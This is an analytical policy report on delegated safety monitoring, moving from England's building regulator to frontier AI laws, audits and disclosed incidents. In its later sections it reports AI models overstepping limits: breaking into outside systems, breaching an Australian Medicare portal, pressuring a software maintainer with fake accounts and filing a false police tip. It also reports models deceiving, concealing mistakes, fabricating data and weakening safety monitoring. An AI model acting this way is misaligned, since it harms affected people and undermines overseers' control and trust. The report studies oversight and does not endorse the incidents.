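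Some inspectors had left just as demand for them rose. Lorna Stimpson, head of the councils' building control organisation, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that the profession had lost possibly 1,000 people when the government made inspectors register and prove their competence. Darren Ettles, who represented private inspectors, replied that some of them had not been competent. Both may be right, but a regulator that raises its standards for inspectors while taking on more work has to expect a shortage of them.

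The delays cost money and also left people living in flats with dangerous cladding while the regulator considered applications to remove it. But the new checks did find serious mistakes. Hansard's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026) records the committee's chair telling the Lords that some applicants could not show how their buildings would avoid collapse, and that others had submitted computer models in which smoke was pumped into the fire exits.

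In the summer of 2025, the regulator set up a central unit for new buildings, with inspectors and engineers under its own control. It also began sending applications for work on existing buildings to large engineering firms in batches of 20 to 40. This meant relying on contractors again, but the regulator chose them itself and a member of its own staff oversaw each batch.

The table compares figures for August 2025 from Housing Today (2026) with figures for the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 from the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026). "Remediation" here means repairing existing buildings, for example by replacing cladding.

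| Gateway 2 measure | August 2025 | August to November 2026 | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median approval time, new buildings | 43 weeks | 20 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Median approval time, remediation | 43 weeks | 32 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Approval rate, new buildings | 39% | 95% | – |
| Approval rate, remediation | 47% | 93% | – |

The improvement for new buildings is large. Roe had hoped to clear most of the 91 old cases by Christmas 2025, and by 25 February 2026 only three were left (Building Safety Regulator, 2026). But approvals still take much longer than the law allows, and the approval rates leave out applications that never reached a decision. FIS (2026), a trade body for the interiors industry, reports that the regulator decided 340 applications between May and August 2026, while another 300 were invalid or withdrawn.

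The total caseload has also grown, from 1,159 live applications in January 2026 to 1,654 at the end of August. In the 12 weeks to 1 May, 740 applications arrived and 621 left the queue, according to the Smoke Control Association's *Latest data reveals delays at Gateway Two* (2026). At that rate, the queue grows by about ten cases a week even if each decision gets faster. Part of the later growth came from developers hurrying to apply before a new levy took effect in October.

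Refurbishments inside existing buildings made up 218 of the 403 decisions in the latest period. The Lords committee had asked the government to exempt less safety-critical work or give it a simpler process, because minor jobs were taking up scarce specialists' time. The government has consulted on simpler rules for work such as replacing fire doors.

Moving approvals to a public body caused only part of the delay. Gateway 2 is also a stricter check than the one it replaced, the early guidance was unclear, and many applications were poor. Still, the regulator's leaders blamed the borrowed teams, and approval times for new buildings halved after the regulator replaced them, which suggests that staffing was a major cause. It is still unknown whether the finished buildings are safer, because no new building that passed gateway 2 has reached gateway 3.

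### A procedure for withdrawing and restoring delegation

The regulator should plan how to take a task back before it delegates it, while it still has staff who know how to do the work. A workable procedure has four parts:

1. **Set triggers in advance.** The original approval should state which results will make the regulator act. Examples are back-checks that contradict more than 5 percent of reports in a quarter, or a critical repair that is 30 days late. A trigger should start an investigation with a deadline. If the regulator then leaves the task with the firm, it should publish its reasons.
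2. **Keep a share of the work in public hands.** The regulator's own staff should do some of the inspections every year, including some difficult ones, so that they stay competent and know the sites.
3. **Withdraw by task or by site.** The regulator should take back the smallest piece of work that deals with the problem. If the danger is immediate and it has nobody to do the work, it should stop the activity or bring in a contractor of its own choosing.
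4. **State the conditions for return.** The firm should know what it has to fix, how the regulator will test the result and who will decide.

An example with invented figures shows why the second and third parts belong together. Suppose a regulator oversees ten plants that each need 100 inspections a year, and one inspector can do 50. If the regulator does a tenth of the inspections itself, it employs two inspectors. Taking over one plant completely adds 90 inspections, so it needs about two more people, and the first two can train them. Taking over all ten plants at once adds 900 inspections, so it needs 18 more people. England was in roughly this position when it moved every high-rise application to a new regulator in one step.

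Taking back a single task works only if the regulator chooses the right one. When the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, it took back a check that came too late to find the faults that mattered. The regulator should therefore find out where the monitoring failed before deciding what to take back, though it may have to halt the work in the meantime.

The regulator can make a statistical test one of the conditions for returning a task to the firm. While officials are still doing the task, the firm's staff could carry out trial inspections, and officials could repeat a random sample of them. If 2 percent of the firm's reports were false, the chance of finding none in 150 repeats would be about 5 percent. Finding none would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the true rate is below 2 percent, as long as the firm can't predict which inspections officials will repeat.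 The regulator should also confirm that the firm has fixed the original cause and that no investigation into pressure on its monitors is still open. It can then return the work in stages, with extra back-checks for the first year.

### Whether triggers make firms hide bad news

A firm that knows it will lose a task after five adverse reports has a reason to write only four. English building control offers some evidence of this problem. Private inspectors risked losing a client if they handed a case to the council, and some waited too long to do it. At Y-12, the contractor's daily lists of broken equipment seem to have been fairly candid, but a long list carried no penalty. If NNSA had promised to replace the contractor once the list reached a certain length, the contractor might well have shortened the list without making any more repairs.

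The regulator can reduce this problem by choosing triggers that the firm doesn't control. The number of faults a firm reports is a bad trigger, and a much better one is the number that officials find and the firm failed to report, because the firm can lower that number by being honest. At Y-12, a good trigger would have been a camera that failed a surprise test and was missing from the list, or one that stayed on the list past its repair date. The repair-date trigger still gives the contractor a reason to leave a camera off the list, so the surprise tests have to be frequent enough to make that risky.

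A firm should normally keep the task if it reports a serious problem and fixes it, but lose the task if it hides even a smaller one. Some firms will still hide problems, particularly where nobody can repeat the measurement. But leaving everything to officials' discretion is also risky, because they can always find a reason to wait. Federal officials at Y-12 saw the broken camera on their list for months, and no rule specified when they had to act.

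## Rules that delegate safety monitoring at frontier AI developers

As of December 2026, no American law in force requires a frontier AI developer to hire an outside safety auditor. Illinois will be the first state to require one, from 2028. California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Six companies have made a voluntary promise to the White House to hire auditors. The European Union gained the power to fine developers in August 2026.

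The table compares the rules that companies have agreed to or lawmakers have enacted.

| Rule | Who monitors | Who chooses and pays | What the monitor may see | Who receives the report | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary, signed September 2026) | An internal team and an outside auditor | The developer | Left to the developer and the auditor | A committee of the developer's board | No legal penalty |
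| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | The developer's staff, plus outside evaluators if it wants them | The developer | Whatever the developer allows | The public, though some summaries go only to the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer's staff, plus outside evaluators if it wants them | The developer | Whatever the developer allows | The public and a state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
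| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The developer's staff and an outside auditor | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary, under security rules the developer can set | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice (fines since August 2026) | The developer's staff and outside evaluators, with exceptions | The developer, though the EU can also run its own tests | Enough to test the model properly | The EU's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model |

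### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump published the two-page document on his social network, Truth Social. It commits each company to four layers of checks, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

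1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and they should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
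4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The fourth layer lets the monitors report outside the production hierarchy, but only as far as the board. Unlike Canadian insurance actuaries, they have no duty to tell the government if the company does nothing, so officials might never hear about a finding that the directors ignored.

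The Accord contained no dates, so the companies and the administration's AI task force set some on 3 December. According to Stan, each company must have its internal team and auditor in place and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December. It must have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording for the board committee is weaker. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post, the companies "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January.

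An auditor may therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. That delay matters little, since a new auditor needs time to learn the business anyway. A bigger problem is that each company writes its own standards, so a clean audit would show only that the company follows rules it chose. But the companies agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, which may expose unusually weak standards to criticism from competitors.

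The audits have no completion deadline, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December, fully keep its promise and receive no report for years.

Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The Accord acknowledges that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later.

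Existing law might help a little to enforce the promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force. A company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor could face FTC action, but one that hired a weak auditor and gave it little to examine probably would not.

### California and New York

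California's SB 53 uses the 10^26 threshold, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much they involved outside evaluators, though they don't have to involve any. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes the same approach.

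Both laws depend on what developers disclose about themselves, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out. They are still stronger than the Accord, because developers can be fined for making a false statement about catastrophic risk or failing to follow their published framework.

This is close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that a framework takes effect without either state's approval. A developer can therefore lower its risk of a fine by promising less. For example, a commitment to test "where appropriate" is almost impossible to break, unlike a commitment to test every model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. Outsiders can notice the difference when frameworks are published, but publication doesn't give them a way to correct it.

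### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois added an outside audit to the same template when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither the California nor the New York law has an equivalent requirement. SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't need a framework or an auditor until 1 January 2028.

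The text of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets out how the audit works:

1. The developer hires a third party each year. The auditor must have demonstrated its competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
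2. The developer gives the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything published under the act. It may forbid the auditor to take notes or copies, and may insist that it read documents on the premises.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviation and assesses the company's internal controls. This includes whether the senior staff in charge have enough power to do the job. The lead auditor signs the report.
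4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

The ban on financial interests removes an obvious conflict of interest but leaves the main one, which is that the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as polluting plants did in Gujarat. Gujarat limited plants to three years with the same auditor, but Illinois has no such limit. The act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could sell the developer other services.

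An auditor that writes a false report faces little risk of punishment by the state. The act's penalties apply to developers, and it doesn't assign any official to license auditors or repeat their work. Repeating the work would also be difficult if the auditor had taken no notes or copies off-site.

The developer also controls most of what the state sees. It can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. Officials can ask for the report, but their copy is subject to the same redactions. They need to read about weaknesses in a developer's security, even though it is reasonable to keep those passages from the public because they could help a thief. Lawmakers seem to have expected that officials would sometimes hold full copies, since the act exempts unredacted reports in the state's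 possession from public-records requests, but no clause requires a developer to provide one.

The audit mostly checks whether the developer complies with its own framework. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, such as how it secures unreleased models and how it decides that a model is dangerous, but the act sets no minimum standard for any of them. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a framework that allowed dangerous models to be released. The assessment of internal controls goes further than a checklist and may be the most useful part of the report.

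The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer with the minimum revenue of $500 million, and a $3 million fine is about half an hour of revenue for one that makes $50 billion a year. Bad publicity might cost a developer much more than either fine. The act gives no one the power to stop a release.

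Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 72 hours in Illinois and New York and within 15 days in California (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline, and Illinois defines it narrowly. It covers death or injury after a model is stolen or its developer loses control of it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

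Mascellino reports that by September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Nobody died, so Illinois would probably not require such cases to be reported unless the model had also deceived Anthropic. A regulator that hears only about disasters and near-disasters can't learn much from smaller failures, which are far more common.

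The act requires large developers to send the emergency agency summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months. A developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule by notifying the state in writing.

Illinois would let a developer comply with parts of its regime by meeting a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the emergency agency had designated as equivalent or stricter. The federal rule would have to include independent audits. The Accord doesn't seem to qualify, because it is a set of promises and its four layers include no duty to report incidents.

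### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on companies whose general AI models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These companies must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They can choose to sign the act's code of practice, which gives them a recognised way to show that they meet these duties. When the code opened for signature in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI (which SpaceX now owns) signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show by other means that it does.

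Unlike any American state law, the code calls for signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test what the model can do, and to give them enough access, information and time. The Illinois auditor instead checks whether the company followed its procedures.

A company can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when it shows that the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any, though it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception is a sensible response to a shortage of evaluators, but it gives a company little reason to help end it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits, lists rapid growth in the number of auditors among its conditions for success.

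The company chooses and pays these evaluators too, but here the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to check the results since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, ask for access to the source code, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. Companies with models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

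Unlike Illinois's act, these powers let a public body judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. The fines are also large enough to matter. The maximum for a company with revenue of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, 500 times the highest penalty for one violation in Illinois. A company could respond by keeping a model out of Europe, but it would lose a large market.

### The FRONTIER Act

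The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would fill some of the gaps in the Illinois law. It would require audits and put the largest developers under independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to examine AI developers. It also provides for annual reports on auditors' independence and for emergency orders.

Licensing would give the government leverage over auditors. In Illinois, an auditor that overlooks a violation risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, but an IVO that lost its licence would lose all its regulated clients at once. The threat of losing a licence is credible only if someone checks the IVOs' work. TÜV Rheinland, which also had official approval, never examined a PIP implant.

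The annual reports could help with this if they include information awkward for the auditors, such as how much of their income comes from each developer and how often a developer replaced an auditor after an unfavorable report. A statement that every auditor has a conflict-of-interest policy would help very little.

Emergency orders would be the top of the enforcement pyramid. The state laws provide for nothing stronger than fines, so a state that learned of an imminent danger would have to look for powers in other laws. But an emergency order is useful only if the government learns of the danger in time, and the bill has no whistleblower protection, so the people most likely to see the danger first would have to rely on other laws for protection. The Trump administration strongly opposes the state laws, and if Congress also overrode them, the lack of whistleblower protection in the bill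 would matter even more.

### Protection for employees who report dangers

California gives the clearest protection of the three states. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. An employee who sues has the same favourable burden of proof as an American aviation worker, and the court can award them legal fees.

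Illinois copied the ban on retaliation but not the remedy. Its list of violations that carry a civil penalty leaves out retaliation, and the act gives individuals no right to sue. An employee dismissed for reporting a danger would have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act.

Both states define a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This includes the safety team, but it may not include an engineer in another department who discovers that the company gave its auditor false figures, and contractors don't clearly count as employees. Illinois also lets a developer bind its auditors to confidentiality, while its ban on contracts that silence people covers only covered employees. An auditor who found a serious danger and saw the developer redact it would have no clear way under the act to report it to the state.

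Large developers in both states must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. In Illinois, the company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts these internal reporting duties among the act's distinctive features. Monthly updates would have helped the safety committee at Pike River. But so few people know enough to report some dangers that managers may guess who reported them.

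Illinois may also have made a drafting mistake. The act exempts from public-records requests any covered employee's report "made under Section 30", but Section 30 deals with how the act fits with other laws, and the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court might well treat this as a slip, but an employee deciding whether to write to the state can't be sure of that.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own, so employees in New York depend on the state's general labour law, which also covers former employees and independent contractors. To be protected, workers must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before they go to the authorities. There are exceptions, such as imminent danger or a reasonable fear that the employer will destroy evidence, but a worker who misjudges whether one applies could lose protection.

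The EU's rules are the broadest. Its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff, lets people report directly to the authorities, and makes an employer that punishes a whistleblower prove that the punishment wasn't for the report. These rights are most useful to people who work in Europe, because an engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report but would probably struggle to enforce European employment rights against an American company.

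None of the Accord's four layers protects employees who report to the government. The internal team in the second layer may need this protection most, since its job is to find faults in its employer's controls.

### The public bodies behind the rules

In Illinois, the reports go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and in California they go to the state's emergency services office. These agencies know how to respond to disasters, but their usual work does not prepare them to judge an AI developer's safety analysis. New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services, which already examines banks and insurers and is used to dealing with companies that know more than it does.

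Illinois can fund specialist staff by charging large developers for the cost of running the act, in proportion to their shares. If the agency hired ten specialists at a total cost of $500,000 each per year, and six developers split the bill equally, each developer would pay about $830,000 a year. That is less than 0.2 percent of the minimum revenue that makes a developer "large". The state's pay rules might still prevent it from offering such salaries. More fundamentally, the act requires the agency to collect and review reports but not to inspect anyone, so the agency could find it hard to justify hiring ten specialists at all. The agency's first annual report on what it has learned is due by January 2029.

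The European Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. That is a large number to oversee fewer than a dozen leading developers, but many of the staff do other work, such as supporting European AI companies and research. The office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. Commissioners who want European companies to succeed, or who are negotiating with Washington over trade, could have reasons to be lenient with a developer.

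The federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Department of Commerce, and can neither force a company to take part nor fine one. Who it should report to is now in dispute. The Commerce Department also promotes American industry, which is a reason to move the centre elsewhere. If intelligence officials ran it, they could give it access to secret information about threats, but they would probably publish less of what it found. In either case, a senior official who dislikes a test result should not be able to suppress it without leaving a record.

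The task force that oversees the Accord is led by political appointees, the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. It began work in October on a 120-day timetable and told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The companies' main commitments are still voluntary, so the warning relies on political pressure. Such pressure can quickly sway companies that want the president's goodwill. However, it can end just as suddenly, and a company on good terms with the White House has less to fear from it.

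A separate executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to advanced models a month before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. Early access reduces the government's dependence on company test results, although a month is short for testing a complicated model, finding a problem and checking the developer's fix.

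The framework for these government reviews is secret. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes critics' fear that the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. The government has a good reason to hide the exact test questions, since developers could train their models to pass them. But it could still publish which dangers it tests for, who makes the decision and what result would lead it to ask for a delay. Without that information, nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether officials check the developers' work or just accept it.

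## How monitoring by AI developers and their auditors has performed

AI developers were monitoring their own models before any law required it, and in 2026 they began to publish enough for outsiders to judge the results. OpenAI held back a model that had failed its internal tests. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed cases in which their models had acted without permission, in some cases on government websites. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by 16 October.

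The number of cases is a poor way to compare companies. Outsiders hear mostly about problems that a company found and chose to publish, so a company that searches harder will look worse, as the union coal mines did when their miners reported more minor injuries. It is more useful to compare who found each problem and how long they took to find it.

| Case | Who found it | Time to find it | Who heard about it |
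|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased OpenAI model shows high levels of deception | OpenAI, in internal tests | Found before release | The public, after a newspaper report |
| Anthropic's Claude models break into outside systems during four tests | Anthropic, by searching its records | About seven months in one case | The affected organisations and the public |
| A Claude model acts against real people during a British government test | The government testers | Weeks | Anthropic and the public |
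| An OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI, by searching its records | Up to 54 days | The Australian government, at least 29 days later |
| A Claude model sends a false tip to the police | Anthropic | About two months, including the time to report it | The police and the White House |

### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray 2026: *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

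This case is the best evidence in favour of internal monitoring, because acting on the result was expensive. OpenAI had described the model as state of the art in software engineering, cybersecurity and science, and its competitors were releasing new models every few weeks. However, OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers might soon have noticed that it deceived them. The case is therefore weaker evidence that internal monitoring works for dangers that customers would never see.

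The public learned of the decision because The Wall Street Journal reported it earlier the same day. OpenAI might have announced it anyway, but no rule required it to. Outsiders also don't know what test result would have been good enough, or how many earlier models passed with similar faults. Cancelling a release doesn't prevent harm from models a company uses internally, and most of the disclosed incidents began with internal use.

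### Searching old records for break-ins

Developers test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks by giving it a simulated network to attack. In four such tests, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems instead. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an outside partner had built the tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet.

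Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did in a test, and disclosed them on 30 July. The search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering files for an upcoming outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and then found a fourth case from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known cases again, but no others as serious. At five minutes per transcript, one person would need about 400 years of full-time work to read all 9.2 million, so Anthropic had little choice but to use AI.

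The result is reassuring only if the search rarely misses break-ins, and finding four known cases is a weak test of that. A search that missed one in five break-ins would still find all four about 41 percent of the time (0.8^4). Anthropic could test the search better by planting transcripts of invented break-ins and counting how many the search finds.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the incidents partly on a failure of operational security. It also identified two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The account is fairly frank, and Anthropic notified the affected organisations, but it read the records months later, too late to stop the break-ins.

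Government testers found a similar problem faster. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills in July 2026 and published an incident report on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

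The institute's speed doesn't prove that its methods were better, because 43 runs are much easier to check carefully than hundreds of millions. The institute had also helped to cause the problem by deliberately giving the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. An outside organisation had set up the test in all five of these episodes, so more outside testing also brings risks, and the testers' precautions need checking too.

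OpenAI has made its disclosures more systematic. It published six cases on 16 September and began a new process for reporting safety problems inside the company, as Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. The cases included attempts to conceal mistakes and fabricate data. The new disclosure framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI acknowledged that the industry had not solved monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

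Four more cases followed in October. Forlini reports that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them. Later that month, OpenAI described cases in which agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

### The Medicare breach and the false police tip

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

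The timeline comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on emails and text messages the government released to parliament. The date of the public announcement comes from Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
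| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff first read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have heard | 92 |
| 23 September | The prime minister tells the public | 96 |

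OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The evidence had presumably been in its records since June. The Pike River mine similarly recorded methane readings that nobody analysed, although OpenAI had far more records to read.

The 29 days between documenting the breach and reporting it are harder to excuse. OpenAI then sent its email to an address meant for security tips from the public, and the agency took almost 36 hours to notice it. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for both the breach and the company's response.

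Australia's own monitoring also performed poorly. Services Australia learned of the break-in from OpenAI, and its staff took nine days to tell the prime minister's office. A legal deadline for reporting incidents could have shortened the 29 days, but not the first 54 if the deadline ran only from when OpenAI discovered the breach.

Anthropic was also slow to catch a less serious case. In July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of behaviour and others, such as getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee.

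The company judged that the cases had minimal impact. It notified each government agency involved, briefed the White House, and suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. Suspending access is a sensible response when monitoring takes two months to detect a problem, because it limits the harm even if no one spots the problem in time.

The cases suggest that developers are fairly good at testing a model before release but much worse at noticing what their models do inside the company. They can find serious problems when they search, but they have usually searched only after something went wrong. Voluntary disclosure has worked better than a sceptic might have predicted, though outsiders cannot tell what the companies left out.

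### How twelve safety frameworks scored

A company's safety framework should state who checks for problems like these. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. They took most of their standards from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published the relevant quotations and their reasons for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees with a score can point to the passage they misread.

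Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent, which Stelling and colleagues call the "peer ceiling".

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
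| Governance, including audits and board oversight | 20% | 75% |

The scores are low partly because they measure a young industry against much older ones. The peer ceiling is a fairer standard, because at least one AI company has already committed to each practice. The gap between the median and the ceiling is widest for governance, where companies can borrow methods from other industries without waiting for new science.

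Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, and Stelling and colleagues gave the company 75 percent on that criterion. They concluded that independent oversight of safety decisions was largely absent.

The frameworks also left companies much discretion. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Some had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

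The study measures written promises, so a company may do more or less than its framework says. It credits a commitment even if the commitment is poor, and the scoring involves judgement. It also predates California's law, which may have led companies to revise their documents. The repeated absence of anyone independent of management to check its decisions matters more than the exact scores.

### What internal audit would add

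An internal audit function is a team inside a company that checks whether the company's risk controls work and reports to the board instead of to the managers who run those controls. At an AI developer, the safety team tests models, while internal auditors would check whether the safety team ran the tests it promised, whether anyone changed the pass mark afterwards and whether managers acted on the results.

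The Medicare breach suggests what an internal auditor could do. Each month, the auditor could check a random sample of agent runs to see whether the agents had stayed within their limits. The auditor could also stage a harmless break-in and time how long the monitoring system took to raise an alarm and how long staff took to decide whom to notify. From those two times, the board would have learned that the company might take months to discover and report a real breach.

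Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that an internal audit team could also give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and be a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett acknowledges that the team would slow some work down and that senior managers could capture it. The protections that Boeing's delegates lacked, especially over pay and promotion, would matter just as much for an AI developer's internal auditors.

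A company can employ internal auditors or hire an outside firm. Its own employees learn how the systems work and can be present every day. An outside firm can compare several companies and may find it easier to criticise managers its staff don't work with, but it could lose its contract for doing so. A mixed team is probably best for an AI developer. Permanent staff could review the daily records, and hired specialists could run tests in areas such as biological weapons, where the company might not need a full-time auditor.

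The hired firm should not also be the company's outside auditor, because it would then be reviewing its own work. Arthur Andersen both did internal audit work for Enron and approved its accounts, and American law has since banned that combination at public companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats even an in-house audit team as too close to management to reassure outsiders on its own.

### What an outside auditor needs to see

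Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and dozens of co-authors published *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. They define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party check that verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information, so an outsider's tests of a public chatbot are useful research but don't count as an audit.

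The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. It would have auditors assess the whole company, because an accurate assessment of one product can give a misleading picture of the company. The best-known model may be well controlled while a riskier one runs internally. A company can also change a filter or give a model a new tool after the audit, or protect its public service well but leave the model's files easy to steal.

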